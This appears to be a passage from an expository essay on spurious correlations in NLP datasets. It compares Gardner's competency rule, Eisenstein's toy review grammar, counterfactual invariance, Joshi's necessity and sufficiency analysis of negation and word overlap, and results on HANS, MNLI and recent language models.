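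This is reasonable as a point about English, but near-determinism can't be the whole reason for the exemption. "Nobody" is also nearly deterministic in SNLI, and Gardner and colleagues treat it as a severe artifact. English grammar explains the behaviour of "of", while the habits of paid workers explain that of "nobody". You can't tell these causes apart from the counts, so the exemption relies on the kind of linguistic knowledge that the rule was meant to make unnecessary. Gardner and colleagues could reply that the attachment of "of" is too simple to require complex understanding and so falls outside their rule, but judging which decisions are complex enough also takes knowledge of the task.

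Earlier research on this problem used such correlations openly. In *Prepositional Phrase Attachment through a Backed-Off Model*, Collins and Brooks (1995) predicted attachments in *Wall Street Journal* sentences by counting combinations of four words: the verb, the noun after it, the preposition and the noun after that. Always attaching the phrase to the first noun was right 59.0% of the time. Choosing the most common attachment for each preposition raised this to 72.2%, and their full method reached 84.5%. In development tests, counts for the verb and preposition alone gave the right answer in 80.1% of the cases where the program used them.

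People also do well with such limited information. Collins and Brooks report that three experts in annotating grammar averaged 88.2% when they saw only the four words, compared with 93.2% when they saw the whole sentence. *Attaching Multiple Prepositional Phrases* likewise cites psycholinguistic studies in which the particular words are among the main cues to attachment. These findings make it hard to argue that word-level cues are not part of linguistic competence. They are weaker evidence against treating every single-word correlation as spurious, because the experts could combine four words and use what they knew about forks and spaghetti.

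### The rule as a standard for tests

These objections are strongest if the rule is meant to describe language. Gardner and colleagues can better defend it as a standard for designing tests, which need not resemble ordinary language. An optician's chart shows unrelated letters instead of words so that a patient with poor eyesight can't guess the end of a word from its beginning. Similarly, a test of understanding can contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews with "amazing", even if the negative ones are rare elsewhere.

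Suppose again that 80% of ordinary reviews with "amazing" are positive. A classifier that relies on the word alone will label 80% of those reviews correctly, but only 50% of the "amazing" reviews in the balanced test. A classifier that also handles negation and sarcasm can still do well. On this view, a correlation is spurious if it lets a program score points without the ability that the test is supposed to measure, even if the correlation is real and not accidental. The designer can check for balance by counting, without debating whether each word is a legitimate clue.

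Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, apply a similar standard to tests of visual understanding, in which a model answers questions about images or videos. They define a shortcut as any pattern, "regardless of origin", that makes the visual input unnecessary. For example, a model may be able to answer a question about a refrigerator's height because it already knows how tall refrigerators usually are. That knowledge is as genuine as the knowledge that "amazing" expresses praise, but relying on it doesn't show that the model can judge height from an image.

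Other shortcuts come from the test itself. In VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding, more than half of the answers to counting questions are "2". To measure how much such patterns help, Brown and colleagues trained a language model, without images, on four fifths of the test questions and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had covered every question. Its average score rose from 24.7 before training to 42.7 after.

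This procedure is more selective than a ban on every significant correlation, because it measures how much a program can gain from all the patterns together. When a question can be answered without the image, the designer still chooses whether to vary the answers, rewrite the question or accept the bias. That choice depends on what the test is for, so knowledge of the task matters even under a strict standard.

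Passing a test that is balanced for single words doesn't prove that a program understands reviews, since it may have memorized word pairs. The score also doesn't predict how accurately the program will sort ordinary reviews. A representative sample is a better test of that.

It is also less clear that the standard should apply to training data. Gardner and colleagues say that competency data is needed to evaluate systems and only "presumably" to train them. They also suggest producing the training and test sets by different processes, so that a word's correlation with a label in one is less likely to carry over to the other. A classifier could then learn from ordinary reviews that "amazing" usually signals praise, and the test would measure whether it also recognizes when the word doesn't.

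## Pizza and sushi reviews: the case that knowledge of the task must decide

Nobody knows exactly why "amazing" correlates with favourable film reviews, so it is hard to tell from real data whether the correlation is spurious. Eisenstein invented a miniature language and wrote its rules himself, so he could trace every correlation in it to a cause and ask which ones would mislead a classifier.

Eisenstein uses the name UIF, short for "marginally uninformative input features", for the condition that Gardner and colleagues set for datasets. They asked for an even split between the labels, whereas UIF only requires each feature, taken alone, to be independent of the label. Eisenstein notes that their claims still hold under this broader version.

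### A grammar for restaurant reviews

Every sentence in the language has three parts. X1 names the food ("the pizza"). X2 is a copula (a linking verb) such as "was" or "wasn't". X3 is an adjective such as "delicious". Each sentence also has two labels, Z for the food it is about and Y for its sentiment.

A grammar in this sense is a set of rules for building sentences step by step, replacing general symbols with more specific ones until only words remain. In a probabilistic grammar, each rule has a probability, so the grammar also determines how common each kind of sentence is. Eisenstein's first set of rules picks the food and the verdict together:

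| Food and verdict | Probability | With α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza, positive | (1 + α)/4 | 0.375 |
| Sushi, negative | (1 + α)/4 | 0.375 |
| Pizza, negative | (1 − α)/4 | 0.125 |
| Sushi, positive | (1 − α)/4 | 0.125 |

The number α lies between −1 and 1 and represents the reviewers' tastes. At zero, the four combinations are equally common. Above zero, reviewers prefer pizza to sushi. Further rules put the verdict into words:

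| Verdict | Wording | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Plain copula, positive adjective ("was delicious") | β+ |
| Positive | Negated copula, negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing") | 1 − β+ |
| Negative | Plain copula, negative adjective ("was disappointing") | β− |
| Negative | Negated copula, positive adjective ("wasn't delicious") | 1 − β− |

Thus β+ is the share of positive reviews without negation, and β− is the same share for negative reviews.

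The grammar determines which sentences occur, while a causal model states what affects what. In Eisenstein's model, the text comes first and the labels depend on it, as when an annotator reads a sentence and judges it. The food label depends only on the first part of the sentence, and the sentiment label only on the other two:

(X1, X2, X3) := f_X(U, N_X)

Z := f_Z(X1, N_Z)

Y := f_Y(X2, X3, N_Y)

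The sign ":=" means that the right side determines the left. Each f is a fixed function, each N is random noise, and U covers unobserved circumstances behind the text. The grammar is one possible choice of f_X. X1 does not appear in the last line, so the name of the food has no effect on the sentiment.

### Where the correlations come from

Imagine 2,000 sentences from this grammar, half of them positive, with α = 0.5, β+ = 0.95 and β− = 0.80. These reviewers prefer pizza. They use negation in 5% of their favourable reviews and 20% of their unfavourable ones. If every label matches the intended verdict, the expected counts are:

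| Feature | Positive | Negative | p(positive given the feature) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The pizza" | 750 | 250 | 0.75 |
| Negated copula | 50 | 200 | 0.20 |
| Positive adjective | 950 | 200 | about 0.83 |

The general formulas are (1 + α)/2 for pizza, (1 − β+)/(2 − β+ − β−) for the negated copula, and β+/(1 + β+ − β−) for the positive adjective.

All three features violate UIF, but for different reasons. Pizza predicts praise because of the reviewers' tastes. The negated copula predicts a complaint because unhappy reviewers use negation more often than happy ones. The positive adjective predicts praise because people usually mean it literally.

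Taste also affects the food label. About 66% of the sentences with a positive adjective are about pizza, so a classifier that identifies the food could learn to treat "delicious" as a sign of pizza.

Each of the three correlations disappears under a different condition. Pizza becomes uninformative when α = 0. The copula becomes uninformative when β+ = β−, but if both are 0.9, a positive adjective still indicates a positive review 90% of the time. The adjective becomes uninformative when β+ = 1 − β−, but if β+ = 0.9 and β− = 0.1, unhappy reviewers would write "wasn't delicious" nine times out of ten, so negation would predict the label.

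The last two conditions hold together only when β+ = β− = 1/2. Half of the favourable reviews and half of the unfavourable ones would have to contain a negation, and "wasn't disappointing" would be as common as "was delicious". Eisenstein argues that departures from this balance don't fit any reasonable definition of bias. His grammar produces the correlations without anybody discarding examples, unlike Gardner and colleagues' model of selection. A larger grammar adds more conditions, so he expects full UIF to be "vanishingly rare" in realistic settings.

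### Changing the word and keeping the rest

Eisenstein compares UIF with counterfactual invariance, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define as a requirement on a classifier. Suppose that W is something that should not influence its answers, such as the cuisine in a restaurant review. (They call it Z, the letter that the toy grammar uses for the food label.) Let X(w) be the text that would have existed if W had taken the value w and all else had stayed the same. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to W if

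f(X(w)) = f(X(w′)) for all values w and w′,

except possibly in cases whose total probability is zero. A sentiment classifier that meets this requirement gives "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" the same answer. Eisenstein applies the same idea to the true label and asks whether it would change if somebody replaced one part of the sentence.

The toy grammar proves that neither condition implies the other. Invariance can hold without UIF. Replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the sentiment positive, because it depends only on "was" and "delicious", and the same swap never changes the sentiment of any sentence in the language. Yet with α = 0.5, "pizza" predicts a positive label 75% of the time.

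For the converse, we set β+ = β− = 1/2, so that "was delicious", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" are equally common. As in Schwartz and Stanovsky's four phrases, no word alone carries any information about the label, so UIF holds for both the copula and the adjective. But the label is not invariant to either part, because replacing "was" with "wasn't" reverses the sentiment of every sentence, and so does replacing "delicious" with "disappointing".

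Counting therefore can't show that a word is irrelevant. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, analyse a case with two yes-or-no variables, where the second is equally likely to be "yes" whatever the value of the first. Changing the first may never change the second, or it may change it every time, with half of the cases going from "no" to "yes" and half from "yes" to "no". The balanced "wasn't" behaves in the second way. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences in observed data puts any bound on how often an outcome would stay the same if another variable were changed. In the toy grammar, one could detect the effect of "wasn't" by counting it together with the adjective, but a word that passes every independence test may still affect the label.

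### Whether the text affects the label or the label affects the text

Nobody can observe the counterfactual version of a real text, so Veitch and colleagues looked for consequences of invariance that they could detect in ordinary data. These consequences depend on the direction of causation.

In one of the paper's examples, a classifier predicts whether shoppers will vote a product review "helpful". Shoppers vote after reading the review, so the text affects the label. The review's sentiment, W, should not affect the prediction, so changing "Great shoes!" to "Bad shoes!" should leave it the same. Sentiment could still correlate with helpfulness through a confounder such as product type. Books may get more favourable reviews than other products, and people who buy books may vote more generously.

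A second connection is possible, since an enthusiastic reviewer may write in more detail, which does help readers. Veitch and colleagues call an association "purely spurious" when it has no such useful component. Formally, once one knows W and the part of the text that W doesn't affect, the rest of the text must add no information about the label. If enthusiasm leads to helpful detail, the association fails this test, and a classifier invariant to sentiment would ignore that detail even if it were useful in every setting.

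In the second example, the label affects the text instead of the other way around. A film reviewer decides on a star rating and then writes a text to match. W is the film's genre, which shouldn't influence the predicted rating. Genre and rating may correlate because fans of romantic comedies rate all films more generously than fans of horror. Selection can also create a correlation. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and only excellent horror films attract that many, horror will appear better than it is.

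When the label affects the text, an invariant classifier's predictions must be independent of W among texts with the same label. When the text affects the label and a confounder produces the correlation, the predictions must be independent of W across all texts. A classifier usually can't satisfy both conditions, so a researcher who wants to enforce one must first decide whether the label affects the text or the text affects the label.

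Veitch and colleagues tested this on Amazon reviews by penalizing classifiers during training for violating one condition or the other. In one task, the classifier predicted whether a product was tagged "Clothing", and the sentiment of its review was supposed to be irrelevant. The kind of product affects what people write, so the first condition applies. Enforcing the second made the classifier more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives than training without a penalty did.

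In the helpfulness task, the training data were arranged so that favourable sentiment usually went with the label "unhelpful", and the pattern was reversed in the test data. An ordinary classifier did worse than chance under the strongest reversal. The penalty that matched the causal direction made accuracy more stable, but slightly lower on data like the training set.

### What counting leaves open

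Eisenstein concludes that violating UIF is necessary but not sufficient for a correlation to be spurious in the causal sense. A word that carries no information about the label isn't correlated with it at all, so the violation is necessary. But positive adjectives also violate UIF, and they help determine the sentiment. A search for informative words therefore yields only candidates, and he recommends concentrating on those that the label doesn't depend on, according to a plausible causal model. In the toy data, that means removing the correlation with "pizza" and keeping the one with "delicious".

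The necessity claim holds only for one feature at a time. Suppose that pizza reviews are 90% positive at lunch and 90% negative at dinner, that sushi reviews show the opposite, and that all four combinations are equally common. Neither "pizza" nor "lunch" predicts the label alone, but a classifier that combines the food with the meal can be right 90% of the time without using the adjective. A researcher who checked only single words would miss this correlation.

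Eisenstein proposes partial causal models of language, since he doesn't expect anyone to write one that covers every possible sentence. One example is the claim that replacing an actor's name should not change the sentiment of a film review. Researchers can enforce such claims by adding edited examples to the training data, or test them by changing the name and checking whether the prediction changes. In his view, "no meaningful definition of spuriousness or robustness" is possible without this kind of knowledge.

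Experts may not agree on that knowledge, however. Bell and Wang write that the true causal graph is "almost always unknown", and they use a photograph labelled "tench", a kind of fish, to show how judgements of relevance can differ. Only the fish is relevant in the standard task, which allows one label per image, but to the photographer the picture may show a person proudly holding a catch. Veitch and colleagues likewise leave each analyst to decide whether it is reasonable to use a film's genre to predict sentiment.

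Even the direction of causation in reviews is uncertain. Eisenstein's toy model treats the text as a cause of the sentiment, while the paper he co-wrote with Veitch treats the rating as a cause of the text. He calls the distinction "vexed" and says that many problems fit either description, depending on whether one considers the writer's intention or the annotator's judgement. The choice matters little in a toy example, but the Amazon experiment shows that it can matter in training.

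A causal model at least makes the disagreement explicit. Feder and colleagues, again including Eisenstein, make this point about estimates of cause and effect, which rest partly on subjective assumptions that are easier to inspect once written down. Someone who thinks genre is legitimate evidence can object to a particular arrow in a diagram. Gardner and colleagues' rule avoids this argument only by treating "pizza" and "delicious" alike.

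### Negation also varies between kinds of text

Eisenstein justifies treating "pizza" and "delicious" differently with a principle from Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues called sparse mechanism shift. Complex causal systems usually consist of smaller independent parts, and a move to a new setting tends to change only a few of them. He adds a related observation from linguistics, that frequencies tend to vary between kinds of text while basic facts about words stay the same. Reviewers in another town may prefer sushi, but they will still use "delicious" as praise. A correlation that depends on reviewers' tastes is therefore less likely to hold in a new setting than one that depends on a word's meaning.

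Gardner's side can use this principle to support its own view, because the correlation between "delicious" and praise also depends on a frequency, namely how often reviewers use negation. Eisenstein accepts part of this argument, saying that a classifier that relies on negation being rare has not mastered the task and may fail where negation is more common.

The rate of negation seems to differ considerably between collections of text. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) reports negation in 16.0% of the sentences in the film-review dataset SST-2, compared with 22.6% to 29.9% in general English from online reviews, conversations and books. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) cites an estimate of about 9% for Wikipedia, and *Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019) found explicit negation words in 26% of nearly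 90,000 customer-service tweets. These figures come from different detection methods, so small differences between them mean little.

Negation also varies with the label, as it does in the toy data. Aithal and Tan (2021), in *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews*, found more negations per sentence in negative reviews than in positive ones in every dataset they studied. The rate was nearly double in Yelp restaurant reviews, TripAdvisor hotel reviews and peer reviews of scientific papers. In the negative Yelp reviews, "amazing" was among the 20 positive words that most often came directly after a negation.

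But on average across datasets, only 11.3% of the positive words in negative reviews were directly negated. Aithal and Tan suggest that reviewers also reverse positive words in less direct ways, as in "fail to support", and some of the words are sincere praise within an unfavourable review. The toy grammar doesn't allow for indirect negation or for praise in a negative review.

Some classifiers have trouble when the answer depends on negation. Hossain and colleagues examined 263 SST-2 sentences with negation and found that in 63% of them, removing it would not change the label. RoBERTa, trained on SST-2, had an F1 score of 0.95 on those sentences and 0.86 on the rest, where negation matters. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's answers for a label that are correct with the share of that label's cases that it finds.) This supports the worry that classifiers don't learn negation well from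 ordinary data because they can often predict the label without it, although the sample is small and some of the sentences where negation matters may be harder for other reasons.

Under the toy formulas, if unhappy reviewers used negation half the time (β− = 0.5), 27.5% of all reviews would contain a negation, which is within the range for general English. The probability that a review with a positive adjective is positive would then fall from 0.83 to about 0.66. It would fall below one half only if more than half of all reviews contained a negation, which is well above any of the reported rates. By contrast, pizza would become a sign of a bad review if the reviewers simply preferred sushi.

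The reply is therefore a valid objection to a classifier that relies on "delicious" alone, and a good reason to test classifiers on data with more negation. But it doesn't show that the two correlations are equally fragile, since realistic changes would weaken one and could reverse the other.

Gardner and colleagues do not appear to have published a response to Eisenstein, who thanks Gardner for feedback on the paper. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) describes both positions without choosing between them. It presents a method for listing the shortcuts in a dataset and leaves the user to judge which are undesirable.

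### The adjective and the copula

Causal knowledge separates the food from the rest of the sentence, but not "wasn't" from "delicious". Only "delicious" expresses sentiment, while "wasn't" reverses whatever follows it. One might therefore want a classifier to associate "delicious" with praise without associating "wasn't" with complaints.

Eisenstein concedes that neither criterion supports this preference. Both words violate UIF in the example with 2,000 sentences, and changing either one changes the label. A researcher could resample the data until β+ = β− to make the copula uninformative, but could just as well resample until β+ = 1 − β− to make the adjective uninformative.

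He suggests, without developing the idea, that there might be a reason to single out the copula if we considered many tasks at once and preferred each feature to inform only a few labels directly. "Delicious" would presumably keep its association with sentiment, but "not" occurs in texts of every kind and, without that preference, would become a clue in many tasks.

The same difficulty arises with "not" in inference datasets. Veitch and colleagues assumed that negation words in MNLI should not influence the answer, and the corresponding penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and only slightly reduced overall accuracy. Joshi and colleagues object that this approach mainly suits purely spurious correlations, which they consider the less common kind in language tasks. They argue that neither UIF nor counterfactual invariance holds when the label partly depends on a word, as it does on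 "not".

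## Negation and word overlap in the MNLI inference dataset: features that are needed but not enough

Joshi and colleagues base their objection on a comparison between a director's name and the word "not". The sentence "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" stays positive with any other director's name. But the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", and nobody could tell that if a blank replaced "not".

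"Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?" argues that researchers have called features spurious for two reasons. Some features are irrelevant to the label, such as a director's name in a film review, while others, such as the word "not", are necessary for finding the label but don't determine it alone. The paper puts negation and word overlap, two much-studied features of MNLI, in the second group. Word overlap is the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise.

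### The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

They make the distinction exact with two quantities from the theory of causation. Let X_i be the feature, X_−i the rest of the text and Y the label. Y(X_i = x_i) is the label the text would have if somebody set the feature to x_i.

The probability of necessity (PN) applies to a text that has both the feature and the label y. It is the chance that the label would change if something else took the feature's place:

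PN = p(Y(X_i ≠ x_i) ≠ y | X_i = x_i, X_−i = x_−i, Y = y)

The probability of sufficiency (PS) applies to a text that lacks the feature and has some other label. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label y:

PS = p(Y(X_i = x_i) = y | X_i ≠ x_i, X_−i = x_−i, Y ≠ y)

For PN, the replacement is a random word that fits the context. Averaging over many texts gives one PN and one PS for each feature-label pair.

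Joshi and colleagues illustrate PN with the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor". It entails "The actor paid the doctor", and every word of that hypothesis is in the premise. They then reduce the overlap by changing one word at a time:

| Changed hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The teacher paid the doctor. | Neutral |
| The actor liked the doctor. | Neutral |
| The actor paid the guard. | Neutral |
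| An actor paid the doctor. | Entailment |

Three of the four changes alter the label, so PN would be 0.75 if all four were equally likely. Joshi and colleagues give no exact value, but they conclude that PN is high because a random replacement will rarely be a synonym.

We can work out PS from the same premise. The hypothesis "The teacher paid the guard" is neutral. Replacing its nouns with those from the premise gives full overlap and produces either "The actor paid the doctor", which the premise entails, or "The doctor paid the actor", which it doesn't. If both are equally likely, the PS of overlap for entailment is 0.5.

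"Not" has similar PN and PS values for contradiction. "The actor did not pay the doctor" contradicts the premise, and replacing "not" with "indeed" removes the contradiction, so PN is 1 in this case. To find PS, we add "not" to hypotheses that don't contradict the premise. "The actor paid the doctor" becomes a contradiction, but "The teacher paid the doctor" stays neutral. If these two kinds of hypotheses are equally common, PS is again 0.5.

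Both quantities depend on the context. "The woman was happy" conflicts with "The woman angrily remarked 'This will not work!'" with or without the "not". A film title is usually irrelevant to sentiment, but it matters in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic".

### How necessary word overlap is

Joshi and colleagues estimated PN by having RoBERTa fill in replacements in 20 randomly chosen examples and judging the new labels themselves. They obtained 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for overlap and 0 for an irrelevant punctuation mark. With 20 examples, an estimate of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.1, so these results can't reliably rank negation above overlap. The paper reports no estimates of PS.

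The PN for overlap also depends on which replacement words are used. Swapping "doctor" for "guard" lowers the overlap but also changes what the sentence claims. A synonym lowers the overlap without changing the label, so a researcher who used only synonyms would find a PN near zero. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, "He lives in the northern part of Canada" implies "He stays in a cold place", even though the two sentences share few words. Overlap therefore seems better described as a frequent sign of shared meaning than as a necessary part of entailment. Their argument fits "not" better, because "not" directly changes what a sentence means.

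Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that computing PN and PS takes a lot of work, because somebody has to decide what label each altered sentence would have. They add that knowledge of the task is often enough to judge whether the values are high or low. *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) defines PN and PS for components of a classifier's last layer instead of for words. This can help show what influences a classifier, but it doesn't determine whether a particular word should influence it.

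### Spuriousness as 1 − PS

Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS and call the feature spurious if the result is above zero. "Spielberg" has a PS of 0 for positive sentiment and so a spuriousness of 1. In the examples with the doctor and the actor, word overlap and "not" each have a spuriousness of 0.5.

Read strictly, the definition makes nearly every word spurious, as Joshi and colleagues concede, so it agrees closely with Gardner and colleagues' rule. For example, a review containing "The movie is brilliant" is still negative if the next words are "said nobody who saw it". Joshi and colleagues don't say how low a feature's spuriousness must be for it to count as non-spurious in practice. They add PN to the rule to indicate whether a classifier should use or disregard a spurious word.

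The definition also has trouble with words that reverse a meaning. In one experiment by Joshi and colleagues, a sequence of ten numbers had the label 1 if its first two numbers were equal and 0 otherwise, but the presence of the number 2 reversed the label. Adding a 2 to a sequence labelled 0 changes its label to 1, so the PS of 2 for the label 1 is 1 and its spuriousness is zero. Yet if 2 is equally common with both labels, its presence doesn't help predict the label. PS doesn't reflect this because it counts only sequences that start with the label 0, leaving out those that a 2 would change from 1 to 0. Joshi and colleagues still call 2 a spurious feature. Their idea of a feature that is "not enough" is clear, but 1 − PS measures it better for words of praise than for negation.

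### HANS: pairs in which the overlap rule fails

A classifier trained on MNLI could learn that a premise entails any hypothesis built from its own words. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right for 89% of the pairs it applies to. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation only in the premise, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A classifier could handle those with a second crude rule about negation, leaving 128 pairs that contradict the first rule.

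To find out whether classifiers had learned the overlap rule, McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It has 30,000 pairs, generated from 30 templates, in which the premise contains the words of the hypothesis. Half of the hypotheses follow from their premises and half don't. The templates cover the overlap rule and two narrower versions of it:

| Rule | Premise | Hypothesis that doesn't follow |
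|---|---|---|
| Any hypothesis made of the premise's words follows | The doctors visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Any unbroken stretch of the premise follows | The senator near the lawyer danced. | The lawyer danced. |
| Any complete grammatical unit of the premise follows | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. | The actor slept. |

McCoy and colleagues trained four classifiers on MNLI, including the language model BERT. All four labelled nearly all the entailed pairs in HANS correctly, but mostly scored below 10% on the non-entailed pairs, where guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 0% on pairs like the one with the doctors and the lawyer.

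The difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain this. Crowdworkers averaged 76% accuracy on a sample of HANS and did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs, while three linguists averaged 97%. Other research had also found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore attributed much of the problem to MNLI, which provided too little training signal for BERT to use that ability.

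Adding 30,000 pairs like those in HANS to the training data, about 8% of MNLI's size, largely fixed the problem for BERT without reducing its accuracy on MNLI. But it created new shortcuts. When McCoy and colleagues withheld the entailed passive sentences from training and kept the non-entailed ones, BERT scored 0% on the withheld sentences, perhaps because it had learned that a passive premise never entails its hypothesis.

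### Why two tests of overlap disagree

Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with pairs from MNLI's own development data in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also occur in the premise. They trained both classifiers on MNLI:

| Classifier | HANS, entailed | HANS, not entailed | High-overlap MNLI, entailed | High-overlap MNLI, not entailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 99.2% | 12.9% | 96.4% | 82.5% |
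| RoBERTa-large | 99.9% | 56.2% | 97.1% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa-large appears to rely heavily on word overlap when tested on HANS, but very little when tested on MNLI. Joshi and colleagues attribute the gap to other differences between the tests. Changing the label while keeping the overlap requires changing something else, such as the word order. HANS does this with constructions that are rare in MNLI, including passives and adverbs such as "probably", so a classifier may fail because it doesn't know the construction.

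This is plausible for some of the templates but not for BERT's failure when subject and object swap places, because those sentences are simple and active. The MNLI test may also be too lenient, because a hypothesis with 80% overlap can contain a new word that reveals the answer. For example, the hypothesis "The committee will not meet on Friday" shares six of its seven words with the premise "The committee will meet on Friday", and a classifier that associates "not" with contradiction would label the pair correctly without comparing the sentences. HANS probably overstates RoBERTa's reliance on overlap, while the MNLI subset probably understates it.

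The weakness persists in older classifiers that researchers still use. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava found that BERT-base's accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs was 9.5% after ordinary training and about 54% after training against shortcuts, with large differences between runs.

### Balancing and erasing

If "not" and "Spielberg" relate to the label in different ways, the same remedy should affect them differently. Joshi and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large using word overlap and an irrelevant feature they added to MNLI. They put "!!" at the end of a quarter of the hypotheses so that 90% of the marked pairs were neutral.

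The researchers first balanced the data, discarding examples until the three labels were equally common both with and without the feature. They then trained models on one group and tested them on the other. Accuracy was similar in both groups for "!!", but not for word overlap. RoBERTa trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, although overlap had not predicted the label during training. High-overlap entailments often require knowledge of synonyms, such as "whole week" and "entire week", while low-overlap ones may require knowledge of facts, such as that northern Canada is cold.

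The design exaggerates the contrast. Because "!!" was added arbitrarily, the pairs with and without it were otherwise alike, so a classifier was almost certain to do equally well on both. The overlap test excluded one whole group from training, whereas a researcher balancing a dataset would normally keep both. The result still shows that equal label proportions don't make the two groups equally difficult.

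They next tried to erase each feature from the representation, the list of 1,024 numbers that RoBERTa computes from a pair before choosing a label. Their method, iterative null-space projection, trains a simple classifier called a probe to detect the feature from those numbers. It then removes the direction the probe relied on and repeats with a new probe. After about 300 rounds, the probe could no longer detect overlap well, and accuracy on non-entailed pairs with high overlap had fallen sharply. Erasing "!!" reduced accuracy little. When they erased negation, accuracy stayed fairly high at first but eventually dropped suddenly.

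Joshi and colleagues infer that RoBERTa stores a necessary feature in combination with others, so erasing "not" also damages the model's representation of "not good". Part of the loss may also come from removing hundreds of directions, which is likely to destroy some unrelated information.

Finally, they measured how easily a probe could find each feature after four kinds of training against shortcuts. Their main measure, compression, is the factor by which the representation shortens a description of which examples have the feature. Higher compression means the feature is easier to extract.

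| Training method | Overlap | Negation | "!!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.5 | 2.6 | 47.6 |
| Subsampling (discards examples to balance the labels) | 3.6 | 2.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts (gives more weight to examples where the feature misleads) | 4.2 | 2.8 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss (also changes the weights) | 3.9 | 2.9 | 48.5 |
| Group-DRO (concentrates on the worst-performing group) | 4.7 | 2.8 | 14.7 |

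They conclude that irrelevant features become harder to extract while necessary ones remain. The results for overlap and negation support this, since no method lowered compression for either feature. The results for "!!" support it only partly, because compression fell steeply under subsampling and Group-DRO but only slightly under product of experts, and it rose under debiased focal loss. Even after subsampling, a probe detected "!!" with 97.7% accuracy.

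The number sequences give cleaner evidence. When a 2 reversed the label, the 2 remained easy to extract even if it appeared equally often with both labels. In a version where the 2 had no effect on the label, it became harder to extract as its correlation with the label weakened.

### What to ask of a classifier that uses "not"

For a word like "not", neither Eisenstein's UIF nor counterfactual invariance describes a sound classifier. Data can satisfy UIF and still require the word, as the number 2 shows, and a classifier that keeps the same answer when someone inserts "not" will often be wrong. A sound classifier changes its answer if the rest of the pair makes the negation matter and keeps it otherwise, so the fault to look for is reacting to "not" while ignoring the rest of the pair.

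Gardner and colleagues' position still has some merit here. HANS meets their condition for overlap, because only half of its full-overlap pairs are entailments, and it exposed a fault that MNLI's own test data had not revealed. But a classifier can pass such a test without ignoring overlap or negation, by using them together with word order and the rest of the sentence.

*Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind for language models. "John did not visit PlaceA" makes "John visited PlaceA" false, but leaves "John visited PlaceB" undecided. The negation is the same in both cases, but it makes the other sentence false only when the two events match. Of seven open models, three scored above 85% on all the tests, while the other four were right less than 60% of the time when the events didn't match.

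They studied two of the successful models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, more closely. When the prompt contained one relevant statement and two irrelevant ones, adding or removing "not" in the relevant statement shifted Qwen's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much as the same change in an irrelevant one. For Phi, the ratio was 15.

Doan and colleagues also copied parts of a model's internal state from one prompt to another and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. Just before Qwen answered, copying the part that represents whether two matching statements agree in polarity (both affirmative or both negated) worked at least 99% of the time. Copying a part meant to represent the negation of one statement alone worked only 13% to 15% of the time. This fits Joshi and colleagues' view that models combine a necessary word with its context. But when the events match, agreement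 means "true" and disagreement means "false", so the experiment can't show whether the copied part represents the comparison or the answer.

Both models did worse on real MNLI sentences. Doan and colleagues collected 155 sets of four sentence pairs. Each set had negation in neither sentence, in one or in both, so that "not" in the hypothesis alone didn't predict the label. Qwen labelled 80.2% of the pairs correctly, but got all four pairs right in only 54.8% of the sets. Phi labelled 54.8% of the pairs correctly and got all four right in 18.1% of the sets.

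### Negation and overlap in language models since 2024

Large language models have improved more on overlap than on negation. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 correctly answered all the non-entailed pairs in the paper's test of HANS's general overlap rule, and 73.5% and 80.0% of those for the two narrower rules. *Lost in Inference* reports that base models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families did poorly on HANS without worked examples, but much better with even one. Overlap may still make inference easier. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy tended to be lower where overlap was lower, although those sentences also tended to be longer.

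Yuan and colleagues tested negation by adding an irrelevant truth such as "and green is not red" to MNLI hypotheses. The added clause is true whatever the premise, so the correct labels stayed the same, but GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. The drop isn't all due to negation, because repeated phrases such as "and red is red", which contain no negation, also reduced GPT-4's accuracy, to 67.4%.

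*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) distinguishes between being able to use such clues and needing them. It tested eight language models on new pairs that none of them could have seen. Some pairs imitated MNLI, while others avoided its best-known clues, such as negation in contradictions. With all nouns deleted, the models kept 50% to 75% of their above-chance accuracy on the MNLI-style pairs, compared with 37% to 57% on the others. With everything except nouns and verbs deleted, including "not" and other function words, all seven models tested this way kept a larger share on the pairs that avoided those clues.

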